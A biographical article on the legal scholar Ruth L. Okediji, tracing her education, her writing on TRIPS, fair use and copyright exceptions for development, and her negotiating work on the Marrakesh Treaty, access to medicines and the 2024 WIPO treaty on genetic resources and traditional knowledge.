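# Ruth L. Okediji: legal education, teaching career and public service

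## How did Okediji come to study intellectual property law?

Ruth L. Okediji is a Nigerian-born scholar of international intellectual property (IP) law, which governs rights over inventions, writings, brands and similar creations across borders. According to her Harvard Law School faculty page, *Ruth Okediji*, she is the Jeremiah Smith, Jr. Professor of Law and co-directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. Much of her work concerns how IP rules affect poorer countries. She signed her early articles Ruth L. Gana, and some journal archives still list them under that name.

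### What patents, copyright and TRIPS do

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years. Copyright gives an author control over the copying of a particular text, song, picture or computer program, but not over the ideas in it. The standard defence of both is economic. A new drug costs a lot to develop and very little to imitate, so fewer firms would take the risk without a period of exclusive sales, and the same reasoning applies to books. Buyers pay more as a result, because while the patent lasts, a factory that could make the same pill for a fraction of the price normally needs the owner's permission, which the owner can refuse.

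Okediji gave two examples in a 2022 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, *Protecting Indigenous Knowledge in Intellectual Property Law*. One was India, where medicines had once cost more than in the United States. The government stopped granting patents on pharmaceuticals, and Indian firms then supplied generic medicines to much of the world. The other was her own copyright casebook, which sells for $300. She was pressing her publisher to lower the price, and said students in poorer parts of the world work from photocopies of older books because they cannot afford new ones.

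India could drop drug patents because no treaty stopped it. The two main IP treaties, the Paris Convention of 1883 on patents and the Berne Convention of 1886 on copyright, mostly required member states to treat foreigners no worse than their own citizens. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency in Geneva where governments negotiate most IP treaties, administers both but has no power to punish a country that violates them.

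The 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) took away much of that freedom. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had to accept TRIPS, so a country that wanted the trade benefits had to take the IP rules as well. Okediji, writing as Gana (1995), described these rules in their first year in *Has Creativity Died in the Third World*. Members must grant twenty-year patents in virtually every field of technology, follow nearly all of Berne, and let their courts award damages and order the destruction of infringing goods. If one member accuses another of falling short, the two must first consult. After sixty days the complainant can ask for a panel, and either side can appeal the panel's decision. If the loser still does not comply, the winner may seek authority to withdraw trade concessions, so a dispute about drug patents could lead to higher tariffs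 on the losing country's exports.

TRIPS was a sharp break for developing countries. Earlier trade rules had mostly forbidden discrimination. According to *TRIPs and Developing Countries*, TRIPS was the first agreement in the system to harmonise domestic policies, and it gave poorer members more time to meet some obligations but did not reduce the obligations themselves. Raghavan (1995), reporting from Geneva, summarised the view of Reichman, a professor at Vanderbilt Law School, that the change imposed short- and medium-term social costs on these countries and that they would soon face pressure to accept still higher standards. The UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which advises developing countries on trade and related law, published its own study, *The TRIPS Agreement and Developing Countries*, in 1996.

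Okediji objects partly on historical grounds. She told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that the young United States gave foreign authors no copyright, and that Charles Dickens complained about earning nothing when his work was sold on American streets. The country wanted cheap books to educate its citizens, and adopted Europe's higher standards only once it could produce more for itself. She thinks developing countries are now in the same position but do not have the same choice.

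### New York and Jos

Okediji traces her interest in the subject to reading. She was seven when her family moved from Nigeria to New York City, she told Bolotnikova in *Ruth Okediji, intellectual property law expert*, a short magazine profile. Until then she had never heard the word "race". At her private school she kept feeling a hostility she could not understand, and she started going to the New York Public Library. "The books raised me," she said. She links this reading to her later work, noting that copyright developed with the printing press and often does not cover the art and poetry of Indigenous peoples. The story explains her sympathies better than her choice of field, since she says she was already a student when she first heard of patents.

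She returned to Nigeria for university and earned an LL.B. from the University of Jos in 1989. Emmanuel Ogebe, a lawyer who also graduated from the Jos law faculty, called her "my big sister from UJ" in a report by Ajobaju, *Nigerian Harvard Law Prof Ruth Okediji inducted into American Academy*. The LL.B. is a first degree in law that Nigerian students can begin straight from school, whereas the ordinary American law degree, the J.D., follows an earlier degree in another subject.

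To practise law in Nigeria, a graduate with an LL.B. must also complete the Nigerian Law School and then join the bar. It is unclear whether Okediji did so. Justia's *Ruth Gana Okediji*, an entry in an American directory of lawyers, lists one admission, in New York.

### A 138-page honours paper

Okediji came to patents more or less by accident. She was looking for a topic for an honours paper when one of her mentors returned from a conference and told her, "Go read these papers." The papers dealt with the role of patents in transferring technology to developing countries. She shut herself in her dormitory and read them, an experience she compared in her Harvard Undergraduate Law Review interview to going from black-and-white television to colour. Her own paper on the subject was 138 pages long.

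Technology transfer is the movement of know-how from firms and countries that have it to those that do not. Patents can help because applicants must describe their inventions, and because a firm may be more willing to license its methods in a country where rivals cannot simply copy them. Patents can also hinder it. In a footnote to her 1995 article, Okediji summarised development scholars' complaints that a local inventor may not use a patented machine even after inventing it independently, and that licensing contracts obliged local firms to hand any improvements back to the foreign licensor.

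She did not name the university where she wrote the paper. An honours paper would suit the end of an LL.B., which would place it in Jos. Harvard Law School, however, dates her interest in IP and development to her student years there, and the two accounts would agree if she wrote the paper at Harvard. Her recollection is the more direct evidence of what prompted her interest, although she gave it about three decades later.

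Okediji chose a marginal subject. She recalled that Harvard's law curriculum had one intellectual property class in 1991, and that patent law was mostly for engineers, with little theory and no obvious link to everyday life. Her peers asked her what intellectual property was. As she remembers it, the field had no women and no people of colour.

### Harvard and a historian of Africa

Okediji earned an LL.M., a one-year master's degree in law, at Harvard in 1991 and an S.J.D. there in 1996. The S.J.D. is Harvard's research doctorate in law. It is the field's closest equivalent to a Ph.D. and requires a dissertation.

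Harvard Law School names William Alford, William Fisher and Leroy Vail among Okediji's teachers. Vail, a historian, pioneered African studies in Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and Okediji was his teaching assistant in African history courses. According to the school, her research grew more ambitious in his classes, where she began to ask how colonialism had affected the rate and direction of innovation in Africa and to treat patents as a possible source of technology for the continent.

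The school wrote that account long afterwards, but for Vail and Alford there is evidence from the time. In the author's note to her 1995 article, Okediji thanked Vail, who had read her drafts, as "teacher, mentor and friend", and Alford for his comments on chapters of her dissertation. The note does not mention Fisher. Her footnotes cite a book on southern African praise poetry by Vail and Landeg White for its account of how nineteenth-century Europeans came to rank peoples by literacy and technology. They also cite Alford's work on imperial China, a civilisation that invented printing yet restricted copying, largely to keep classic texts pure and protect the emperor's authority.

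Her honours paper was on patents, but her dissertation, *Problems and Prospects for International Copyright at the Close of the Twentieth Century*, was on copyright. Its subtitle referred to lessons for the United States. The dissertation examined why developing countries had ratified the IP treaties and how they had first entered the system. Most had first come under the treaties as colonies, because the ruling power had signed them, and most joined again in their own right after independence. She cited the dissertation as an unpublished manuscript in 1995, a year before the date of her degree. The best guide to its argument is the article she based on two of its chapters.

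### "Has Creativity Died in the Third World?"

That article runs to thirty-six pages in the *Denver Journal of International Law & Policy*, vol. 24, no. 1 (1995). Its title was a question that had bothered Okediji since she entered the field. She wrote that Western complaints about piracy implied that the Third World stole what it could not create and resisted IP laws because it had nothing of its own to protect. She knew that the term "Third World" had gone out of favour, but she kept it because "developing countries" usually means states, and she wanted to include peoples such as Native Americans and Aboriginal Australians.

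She answers that every society makes things and has rules, based on its values, about who may use or copy them. Patents and copyright grew out of societies that value individual ownership and trade in goods. They are one way of protecting creative work, and TRIPS made them compulsory for everyone. A foreign publisher or trade official may then think that a community that protects its songs and designs in other ways has no law on the matter.

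Much of the article describes those other means. In many of the communities she discusses, rights belong to a clan or other group, and an "owner" is closer to a steward. Among some Native American peoples of the northwest coast, a person could hold title to a thing but not be free to stop others in the society from using it. The Pima-Papago distinguished songs learned from outsiders from songs that spirits gave in dreams, and the dreamer is hardly an author in the copyright sense. Elsewhere, rules were meant mainly to keep an object sacred rather than to encourage new work.

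American copyright covers only works "fixed" in a tangible form, such as writing or a recording, so it does not protect a folktale that elders pass on by speech. Okediji wrote that Berne and TRIPS contained the same requirement, but this overstates the point. Berne lets each country decide whether to require fixation, so a legislature could protect unrecorded stories without breaking the treaty.

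Her fullest example is the 1994 Australian case *Milpurrurru v. Indofurn*, in which a company had imported carpets from Vietnam that copied paintings by Aboriginal artists. The paintings showed creation stories, and under Aboriginal law a group of custodians decides who may paint such a story and on what terms anyone may reproduce it. The Federal Court of Australia held that the importers had infringed the artists' copyright, and it included the cultural harm when it set damages. Okediji reads the case as proof that art in such a community is about much more than commerce. The case also somewhat weakens her argument, because the artists won under an ordinary copyright statute. She raises, but does not resolve, the harder problem of a dispute between an artist and the community. Copyright recognises the individual painter as author, with a right to sell, even where custom forbids the sale.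 A government that has joined the WTO then has conflicting obligations to its trading partners and its own people.

Okediji found the literature on the economic effects of IP rights inconclusive, and did not believe that South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore owed their rise largely to IP law. She only sketched a remedy, suggesting separate rules for "innovation", by which she meant roughly inventions that firms finance for a market. These rules would recognise the money that multinational companies spend, and perhaps also the years that a community has put into perfecting a herbal drug.

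The article has little evidence from Africa, mainly Yoruba talking drums and some general remarks on oral literature. Most of its evidence comes from North America, Australia, imperial China and the Hebrew Bible. On the question that Harvard Law School traces to Vail's classroom, she offers a history of European attitudes but does not measure how colonial rule affected African invention.

Her next article on TRIPS, *Prospects For Developing Countries Under the TRIPs Agreement*, had a different emphasis. Gana (1996) argued that developing countries would not see the economic growth they hoped for unless they built the legal, economic and political structures of free-market systems, in forms that suited their own societies. She argued that patents and copyright alone would not turn them into technology producers. The University of Minnesota, where she later taught, lists the article under Okediji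 (1996), which links the two names.

In 1995 Okediji warned that the new rules might destroy the values on which Indigenous creativity rests. After twenty-one years of TRIPS, she concluded that it had not borne out the worst fears of developing countries or the greatest hopes of developed ones.

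## What did she do at the law schools of Oklahoma and Minnesota?

Okediji began her teaching career at the University of Oklahoma College of Law, as the Crowe & Dunlevy International Law Professor. It is unclear when she arrived, because Harvard Law School listed her Oklahoma posts in order when announcing her appointment in 2017 but gave no starting year. She was also of counsel at Crowe & Dunlevy, an Oklahoma City law firm. Firms give that title to lawyers who work with them without being partners or regular employees.

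Governor Frank Keating, who served from 1995 to 2003, then appointed her to the state's Public Employee Relations Board, which handles disputes between Oklahoma cities and the unions of their police officers and firefighters. She later held Oklahoma's Edith Gaylord Harper Presidential Professorship.

In 2003 she moved to the University of Minnesota Law School as William L. Prosser Professor of Law. According to Robins Kaplan, a law firm where she was again of counsel, she taught contracts, copyright, trademarks, international intellectual property (IP), and IP and development. In 2016 the university's president, Eric Kaler, gave her a McKnight Presidential Professorship, which she held for about a year. One Harvard page ends her Minnesota years in 2016, but the 2017 announcement, which is better evidence, described her as still holding both Minnesota professorships and due at Harvard that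 July.

An endowed chair is a professorship funded by a gift and named after the donor or someone the donor wished to honour. Law schools use chairs to reward senior scholars and to recruit them from elsewhere, so a chair shows how much a school values a professor. It is weak evidence that any particular argument of theirs is right. The McKnight is more selective than most chairs, because deans nominate candidates and the university's president chooses among them. The University of Minnesota Law School reported that Okediji was the third member of its faculty to receive one, after Susan Wolf in 2006 and Michael Tonry in 2011.

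Minnesota also gave her its Stanley V. Kinyon award for the best tenured professor in 2013. The Berkman Klein Center's profile page, *Ruth L. Okediji*, lists earlier teaching prizes from unnamed "other law schools", including the Regents Superior Teaching Award and one for the "Professor Most Likely To Go Beyond the Call of Duty". These probably came from Oklahoma, her only earlier permanent post, although she has also taught at Emory and Duke.

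The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of American law often guide courts, elected Okediji in 2008. She joined the executive board of the Order of the Coif, an honour society for top law graduates, in 2010 and became its president in 2015.

### Fair use and the three-step test

Okediji's best-known early argument concerns limitations and exceptions, the rules that let people use a copyrighted work in certain ways without the owner's permission. Most countries list the permitted purposes. British law, for example, allows "fair dealing" for purposes such as research or news reporting. A use outside the list does not qualify, even if it is harmless.

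The United States has listed exceptions too, along with fair use, a general defence that can cover any purpose. A judge considers why someone used the work, what kind of work it is, how much they took, and how the use affects the market for the original. No single factor decides every case. In 1994 the US Supreme Court held that a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use even though the group sold it for profit. In a country with a closed list of exceptions, a parodist may have no defence if parody is not on the list.

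In 2000, while at Oklahoma, Okediji published *Toward an International Fair Use Doctrine*. In *Global Warming Trend?* (2009), Peltz, an Arkansas law professor, examined how Okediji's argument had held up and called it "prescient".

She began with the three-step test, which national copyright exceptions must pass under TRIPS. A country must confine exceptions to "certain special cases". They must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, which roughly means they must not compete with the ways owners usually earn money from it. They also must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The test dates from the 1967 revision of the Berne Convention, where it covered only the right to make copies. TRIPS extended it to all of an owner's economic rights and made it enforceable through WTO disputes.

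Okediji concluded that no reasonable reading of TRIPS could accommodate fair use. Peltz explains that fair use is hard to describe as confined to special cases because it has no closed list of purposes. Peltz adds that an exception must satisfy all three parts of the treaty test, whereas an American judge may find a use fair even if one factor counts against it.

If she was right, another WTO member could challenge fair use, and Americans might lose a protection for criticism and parody through a trade dispute. She feared that international copyright law would erode freedom of expression in other countries too, because it had no general doctrine to protect users. She proposed writing a fair use doctrine into international law.

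The danger was plausible, because in June 2000 a WTO panel found that an American exemption failed the test. The exemption let many bars, shops and restaurants play radio and television without paying for the music. It was a specific clause in the statute, however, and the panel did not rule on fair use.

Scholars disagreed about her reading of the treaty. Sam Ricketson, whose history of Berne is a standard work, had written in 1987 that the test could not allow a broad exemption, and two later writers followed him. Martin Senftleben disagreed with them in 2004, arguing that common-law countries make law through judgments as well as statutes, and that a long line of decisions makes fair use about as predictable as British fair dealing.

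Samuelson and Hashimoto argued in 2018 that fair use is compatible with the test. They said that other countries accepted it as consistent with the test when the United States joined Berne in 1989, and that American courts have since refined the types of case it covers. In their view, judges also satisfy the rest of the test by looking closely at harm to the owner's market. Sag, in *The Imaginary Conflict Between Fair Use and International Copyright Law*, describes the contrary view as somewhere between "misguided and mischievous". Berne's separate article on quotation is another difficulty for Okediji, because it states that fair quotation "shall be permissible" and does not leave the choice to governments. If "quotation" is read broadly, the treaties already required much of what she wanted to add.

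Events have mostly supported her critics. Peltz noted that by 2009 no government had formally challenged fair use, and that Israel had enacted its own version in 2007. He thought it might no longer be necessary to write the doctrine into international law. But Yu (2019) found that jurisdictions that set out to copy the American model ended up combining fair use with their existing rules.

The argument from American case law is also less help to a country that adopts fair use from scratch. Such a country has no body of judgments to show which special cases it means, and it may be poorly placed to resist a complaint from a larger trading partner. Okediji eventually gave a similar reply in *The Limits of International Copyright Exceptions for Developing Countries* (2019). She accepted that scholars had shown the three-step test to be malleable, but wrote that their arguments rarely reach the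 officials who make trade threats. Rich countries' courts can develop new exceptions without drawing complaints, but she thinks poorer countries are much less likely to be given the same freedom.

Her examples were a stalled copyright reform in Brazil and a disputed one in South Africa. The Brazilian example is weak evidence because the source in her footnote attributes the delay to political turmoil and to campaigners' growing interest in privacy and surveillance.

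During her Minnesota years, Okediji also considered a compromise on fair use together with Jerome Reichman, whose criticism of TRIPS she had long shared. Duke University Libraries' *Fair use, by comparision* describes their suggestion that some uses might serve the public and also earn money. In such cases, a court could allow the use but make the user pay the owner a fair sum, so fair use would work as a compulsory licence. It is uncertain whether American judges could make that change without new legislation.

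### Exceptions for liberty and for development

The 2000 article was mainly about free speech. At Minnesota, Okediji increasingly studied whether copyright exceptions could help poor countries grow. In 2014 she co-edited two books for Oxford University Press, *Patent Law in Global Perspective* and *Intellectual Property Rights: Legal and Economic Challenges for Development*.

Cambridge University Press then published her own edited volume, *Copyright Law in an Age of Limitations and Exceptions*, in 2017. In it, Hughes (2017), in *Fair Use and Its Politics*, treats fair use as an arena of ideological struggle over IP policy. Jessica Litman criticises the idea that every copy of any part of a work needs a licence or an excuse. Okediji adapted her chapter, on exceptions as development policy, into the 2019 article.

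She starts by sorting the exceptions that Berne and TRIPS already allow. Some uses can be free, such as quoting from a book, reporting a political speech or using extracts to illustrate a lesson. Others require payment. In the United States, a singer doesn't need the songwriter's consent to record a cover of a song that another artist has released, but must pay for it. There are also unwritten exceptions, such as those for music at church services or concerts by military bands. Most of these exceptions cover customs older than Berne's right of public performance.

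Okediji calls many of the free uses "liberty-enhancing". They let people criticise, report and argue, and they protect institutions such as the press. She wants to keep and strengthen them, but she objects that they mostly serve individuals and tend to work best where a government already accepts liberal values. For example, a school that cannot afford a textbook gains little from a right to quote from it.

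The treaties neglect "development-inducing" exceptions, which would help a country train its people on a large scale. Here she relies on the economists Paul Romer and Robert Lucas. Older growth theory predicted that similar economies would converge over time, but many did not. Romer and Lucas gave a larger role to the accumulation of knowledge and to human capital, meaning people's skills and education. Students find new ideas largely in copyrighted books and journals. If those are too expensive, fewer people learn enough to use foreign technology or improve on it.

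Exceptions with this purpose would have to cover schools, libraries and government agencies, and address the cost of bulk access. Okediji finds few such exceptions in the treaties. The treaties have no exception specifically for educational institutions or for making and distributing copies for students, and none of them lets a teacher bypass a digital lock for a lesson. More than three-quarters of WIPO's members have some exception for libraries in national law, but it typically covers only single copies for readers or copies for preservation. Some countries have no library exception.

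Okediji writes that developing countries have rarely used the exceptions for teaching and translation, the only ones that bear directly on human capital. She attributes this partly to the treaties, which set owners' rights internationally but leave most exceptions to national legislation. Governments must therefore draft their own rules and guess how much the three-step test permits. Many lack the legal staff to do this, and digital uses also require technical expertise. Officials who try may face pressure from richer trading partners.

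She therefore wants every country to be required to adopt international copyright exceptions for education, libraries, museums and archives. These should be specific enough to work as rules but leave countries some freedom in how they apply them. Rich countries would have to adopt them too, because people in poor countries depend on what teachers and libraries elsewhere may lawfully share. Her example is the free online university course, whose students download and exchange materials across borders. The 2013 Marrakesh Treaty set a precedent by requiring exceptions for people who are blind or otherwise print-disabled.

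One objection is that schools and libraries could buy licences or use the growing supply of free journals and teaching materials. A licence can cover bulk copying and still pay the author, which matters as much to local textbook writers as to foreign publishers. Okediji thinks these options are worth exploring but says none can replace a mandatory exception as a legal baseline. She answers the objection briefly, without comparing the alternatives' costs or how many students each would reach. A baseline would still have some value in negotiations, since a school with a legal right to copy does not have to accept whatever price a publisher asks.

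Nigeria's film industry, known as Nollywood, is a harder case for her. It is among the three largest in the world by some rankings, and Okediji says it grew with little help from copyright. Producers and investors rely on family ties and repeated dealings to keep one another honest, and they borrow freely from foreign films. She concludes that local institutions can serve many of the purposes that copyright theory assigns to legal rights. But the example also suggests that unsuitable copyright rules need not hold back a creative industry, at least where enforcement is weak. She adds in her footnotes that people in the industry have persistently asked for stronger protection. The comparison with education is imperfect, because a film producer can ignore the law more easily than a ministry that buys textbooks from foreign publishers.

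Okediji concedes that corruption, poor infrastructure and weak institutions seem to be far larger obstacles to development than copyright. She does not estimate how much her exceptions would add to schooling or growth. A treaty would not solve the problem of weak legislatures, because many countries would still have to write its exceptions into their own law. She suggests that international law could supply exceptions where countries fail to adopt them, but does not explain how. A treaty would more clearly help governments resist trade pressure, because a government that enacts a required exception can cite the treaty when a trading partner objects.

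## What has she done for UN bodies and governments?

While teaching at Minnesota, Okediji also wrote for the officials who draft copyright laws and negotiate treaties. In *The International Copyright System* (Okediji, 2006), she advised developing countries on limitations and exceptions to copyright. She wrote the paper for a joint project of UNCTAD and the International Centre for Trade and Sustainable Development, a research organisation in Geneva. The two had started the project in 2001 to help officials from poorer countries work out their own aims in IP. They published the paper with a notice that the views were hers, so it is not a statement of UN policy.

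She told governments to use every free exception that the Berne Convention allows, to fit each one to local needs, and to strengthen the institutions that apply them. She also said authorities should enforce exceptions as well as owners' rights. She thought laws against breaking digital locks were "highly premature" for most developing countries.

Those steps would not supply a whole school system with affordable books, so she looked to the 1971 Appendix to the Berne Convention. It lets a developing country license a local publisher to translate or reprint a foreign book for teaching without the copyright owner's consent, provided the publisher pays. The procedure is slow, and a publisher may have to wait three years after a book appears for a licence to translate it. Okediji thought the Appendix could meet the need if governments revised it, which they have not done.

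The paper also set out three reforms of the international system. WIPO members could rewrite the three-step test to take account of the public interest, or adopt the general fair use provision she had proposed in 2000. They could also list the exceptions that most countries already recognise and make them a minimum for every country.

### The 2008 report with Hugenholtz

A second report, *Conceiving an International Instrument on Limitations and Exceptions to Copyright* (2008), described what an agreement on exceptions might look like. Okediji wrote it with Bernt Hugenholtz, who directed the Institute for Information Law at the University of Amsterdam. The Open Society Institute, George Soros's foundation, paid for the report, which drew on a December 2007 workshop in New York whose participants included Reichman and Samuelson.

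They concluded that the three-step test is less of an obstacle than many believe, and that it "most likely" allows American-style fair use as well as European lists of exceptions. This conclusion departed from Okediji's 2000 article and brought her close to her critics' view.

Hugenholtz and Okediji argued that countries needed a new agreement even though the treaties already left them this much room. Each country had used its freedom differently or not at all. A common set of rules would help weaker states, make cross-border trade more predictable, and limit the pressure that powerful countries apply through bilateral deals. They suggested grouping exceptions by purpose, such as promoting innovation or protecting vulnerable groups. Mara (2008) reported in *Panellists Outline Strategies On Exceptions And Limitations To Copyright* that some exceptions in each group would be mandatory and others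 optional. For example, reverse engineering might be mandatory, while moving a work from one format to another might be left to each country.

They recommended starting with soft law, a text that states endorse without being legally bound by it, perhaps through a joint initiative of WIPO and the WTO. Soft law is easier to negotiate and amend, and it can later become a treaty. But it offers little protection to a government under trade pressure, and in later academic work Okediji called for mandatory exceptions instead.

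Library and consumer groups presented the report at a WIPO side event on 11 March 2008, five days after the report was dated. Chile, Brazil, Nicaragua and Uruguay had just asked WIPO's copyright committee to study national exceptions and agree on minimum standards. An official from Chile's education ministry had attended the New York workshop, so the authors had been in contact with at least one of these governments, though that does not show who influenced whom.

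WIPO members have not adopted a general instrument. Their General Assembly has asked the copyright committee to work towards one since 2012, according to *Namibia now leads Africa Group in negotiations for formulating norms*, an update from the South African law firm Adams & Adams. In 2025, Namibia was still asking for exceptions for libraries, schools, museums and archives on behalf of the African Group, the bloc in which African states negotiate together.

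Harvard Law School lists Okediji as a member of a National Academies committee on how copyright policy affects innovation in the digital era. The National Academies advise the US government on science and technology. The committee's 2013 report called for much more research because the two sides in copyright disputes had little data to support their claims.

### Books for blind readers

The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 is the only binding treaty to come out of WIPO's work on exceptions. Blind people need books in braille, large print or audio, but publishers produce few. During the negotiations, campaigners commonly estimated that fewer than one book in ten was available in these formats. They called the shortage a "book famine", and a speaker at the treaty's 2026 assembly still used the phrase, according to the International Publishers Association's *10th anniversary celebrations at WIPO begin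 with Marrakesh Treaty Assembly*.

Copyright was part of the cause. Turning a novel into braille makes a copy, and in many countries a charity needed the copyright owner's permission to do it. Even where national law allowed the copy, it usually didn't allow the charity to send it abroad. A British charity might lawfully record a textbook but be unable to send the recording to a blind student in Nigeria, where another charity would have to record the book again.

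The treaty requires each member to let people and approved organisations make accessible copies without asking the copyright owner. Members must also let those organisations send copies to readers in other member countries, and must allow imports. If the law protects digital locks, the government must make sure that the locks do not stop people from using the exception. The treaty also covers people with dyslexia and those who cannot hold a book or turn its pages. As concessions to publishers, a country may limit its exception to books not already on sale in the format at a reasonable price, and may require payment to the owner.

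Harvard Law School describes Okediji as chief technical expert and lead negotiator for Nigeria at the Marrakesh conference. A profile by Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, adds that she helped lead the African Group. Both biographies were written afterwards, but there is some evidence of her role from the negotiations themselves.

Okediji made a statement for Nigeria at WIPO's copyright committee, and the blog Competition Wave copied the live captions. The captions contain errors, such as "ordering counsel" for "Order in Council". She said that British copyright law had come to Africa under that order 100 years and 30 days earlier. The order dates from 24 June 1912, which puts the speech on 24 July 2012.

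She asked WIPO to convene a diplomatic conference in 2013, the meeting at which states settle and adopt a treaty. She said the response to blind readers must be "law, not sentiment". Four years earlier she had recommended soft law as a first step for copyright exceptions in general. The treaty for blind readers had a much narrower subject, and the United States and the European Union had at first preferred a non-binding recommendation.

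In another statement, which Competition Wave also copied, she spoke for the African Group as well as Nigeria. She introduced herself as a librarian's daughter and asked that a treaty on libraries, which WIPO does not have, give priority to lending and parallel importation. Parallel importation means buying lawful copies abroad and bringing them in without the local rights holder's consent.

Governments adopted the treaty in Marrakesh on 27 June 2013, at the conference she had asked for. Afro-IP (2013), a blog on African IP law, reported that the head of the Nigerian Copyright Commission had promised swift ratification. Nigeria's ambassador handed over the ratification four years later, in October 2017, according to TheNigeriaLawyer (2017). The president signed the law implementing the treaty in March 2023.

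In 2017 Okediji, Laurence Helfer, Molly Land and Jerome Reichman published a guide to the Marrakesh Treaty for the World Blind Union. They treat the agreement as a human rights instrument as well as a copyright treaty, and advise governments to interpret its terms in the way that best helps people to read.

### Has her advice changed national laws?

Institutional biographies credit Okediji with influencing government policy. The United Nations announcement *Secretary-General Appoints Two Former Presidents, 14 Others as Members of High-Level Panel* (2015) states that many national governments have used her work in forming IP policies, but it does not name a government or a law.

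Nigeria's new Copyright Act contains much that Okediji has argued for. It has broad exceptions for libraries and an open-ended version of fair dealing, and it prevents contracts from overriding the exceptions. But *Copyright reform in Nigeria*, by EIFL, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for libraries, traces some of the library provisions to its own model law. Mayowa (2019), in *A Brief Review of the Nigerian Draft Copyright Bill 2015*, attributes an earlier draft to a committee of copyright officials and representatives of professional bodies. Okediji may have advised some of these people, but the resemblance between the Act and her writing does not establish that she did.

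### Access to medicines

In November 2015, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up a panel on medicines. Ruth Dreifuss, a former president of Switzerland, and Festus Mogae, a former president of Botswana, chaired it. Okediji was one of the fourteen other members. The rest included the chief executive of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, the chairman of the Indian generics maker Cipla, a retired Australian judge, and campaigners for people with HIV.

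Ban asked the panel to look for ways to make treatment affordable and still reward the invention of new drugs. Firms mostly do research where they expect a profit, and a patent is worth little if patients cannot pay for the drug, so diseases of the poor get little attention. The UN gave the example of Ebola, which had just killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa.

*The United Nations Secretary-General's High-Level Panel on Access to Medicines Report* (September 2016) urged WTO members to make full use of the freedom that TRIPS leaves them. For instance, a government may license a local factory to make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent, as long as the owner is paid. The panel had heard that richer countries pressed others not to do this. It wanted members to report such pressure to the WTO and to act against the countries responsible.

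It also proposed a binding convention that would separate, or "delink", the cost of research from the price of the drug. Governments would pay for research through grants or prizes, and manufacturers could then sell the drug for little more than it costs to make. Governments would begin with a non-binding code. Companies would have to disclose what they spend on research, production and marketing, and how much public money they receive.

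The US government and the large drug companies' trade associations objected to the panel's mandate to study conflicts between patents and public health, because they thought it made patents look like the main problem. Many patients go without unpatented medicines because clinics are short of staff or supplies do not arrive. Companies also warned that weaker patents would mean fewer new drugs.

The panel's supporters replied that new hepatitis C drugs had strained health budgets even in rich countries, and that better clinics would not lower the drugs' prices. Dreifuss had claimed only that patents "could, in certain instances", get in the way of public health, which is compatible with the objection about staff and supplies. The worry about research is more serious, because nobody has tried delinkage for the whole drug industry and governments would have to pay for it.

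The panel wanted the UN General Assembly to hold a special session on the subject by 2018, but the Assembly did not. In 2019 the World Health Assembly urged governments to share information on the prices they actually pay for medicines, a much weaker measure than the disclosure the panel had sought. The report is a joint work and does not identify Okediji's contribution. The panel's concern about trade pressure matches an argument she made in her own name in 2019.

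### A patent treaty on traditional knowledge

Okediji's most recent treaty work, on the GRATK Treaty of May 2024, is on the same subject as her 1995 article, the creations of communities that patents and copyright overlook. The treaty covers genetic resources, such as plants and microbes, and the traditional knowledge that Indigenous and local communities hold about them.

In *Making Room at the Table*, Okediji (2025) gives examples of the practice that led to it. In 1995 the US patent office granted a patent on turmeric for healing wounds, a use long familiar in India. Indian scientists sent in ancient Sanskrit texts, and the office revoked the patent two years later. In southern Africa, San people chewed the hoodia plant to hold off hunger on desert journeys. A South African research council learned of this and patented the active compound for a diet drug without consulting the San. A director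 of the council's British partner company had assumed the San were extinct. The San negotiated a share of the royalties in 2003, but the drug failed commercially.

The treaty requires patent applicants to name the country a genetic resource came from and the people or community that provided any associated knowledge. Applicants who do not know this can name another source, such as a seed bank. If they do not know of any source either, they must declare that.

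The duty applies only if the invention is "based on" the resource or the knowledge. This means that the resource or knowledge must have been necessary for the invention, and that the invention must depend on the resource's specific properties or on the knowledge. The hoodia compound would meet this test for the plant, since the compound is what makes the plant suppress hunger. The San's knowledge is a harder case. The researchers knew where to look because of it, but a company could argue that it was not "necessary" because a chemist might have found the compound without it. National patent offices and courts will have to decide how strictly to read the word.

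Countries must have effective sanctions for applicants who fail to disclose, but they may not cancel a patent for that reason alone unless the applicant meant to deceive. Developing countries had wanted a stronger rule. Patent offices do not have to check whether a disclosure is true.

### How the negotiators got a vote

Colombia proposed a disclosure rule at WIPO in 1999. The resulting dispute led members to set up a special committee in 2000, which held talks for more than two decades. Goss (2025), in *25 Years in the Making*, notes that the committee's mandate was never secure because it had to be renewed every two years. Ian Goss, an Australian official, chaired the committee from 2016 to 2022 and wrote the draft that became the treaty.

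WIPO nearly always decides by consensus, which let a few opponents block a final conference. Okediji writes that this changed in July 2022, when a group of mainly industrialised countries forced a vote on a resolution about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Diplomats from developing countries saw that they could call a vote too. They offered a package in which WIPO would hold one conference on genetic resources and another on a design treaty that the European Union had long wanted.

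African ambassadors asked the Nigerian delegation to write the proposal. The African Group adopted it unanimously, which gave it the backing of 54 countries, and a separate team studied WIPO's rules and estimated how each state would vote. Late changes to the wording won the EU's support, and the proposal passed. Okediji's account comes closest to describing how she negotiates, although she credits the delegation and does not single out her own part. It shows that she prefers to trade one side's treaty for another's and to count votes early. In her closing remarks in 2024, she said the work was "not perfect, but it is pragmatic".

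WIPO's published participant list for the final conference includes her among the advisers in Nigeria's delegation, as "Senior Expert, Lead Negotiator". An ambassador headed the delegation, and Chidi Oguamanam, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was another adviser. Afro-IP (2025) lists Okediji and Oguamanam among the many Africans who contributed over the years, along with Vivienne Katjiuongua of Namibia, who chaired one of the conference's two main negotiating tracks.

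### What the treaty is worth

Okediji, herself a negotiator, calls GRATK a formalities treaty, one that governs the paperwork of a patent application. It gives communities no new rights over their knowledge, does not change what an inventor can patent, and does not cover profit sharing. The Convention on Biological Diversity and its Nagoya Protocol cover profit sharing, and disclosure may help countries enforce them.

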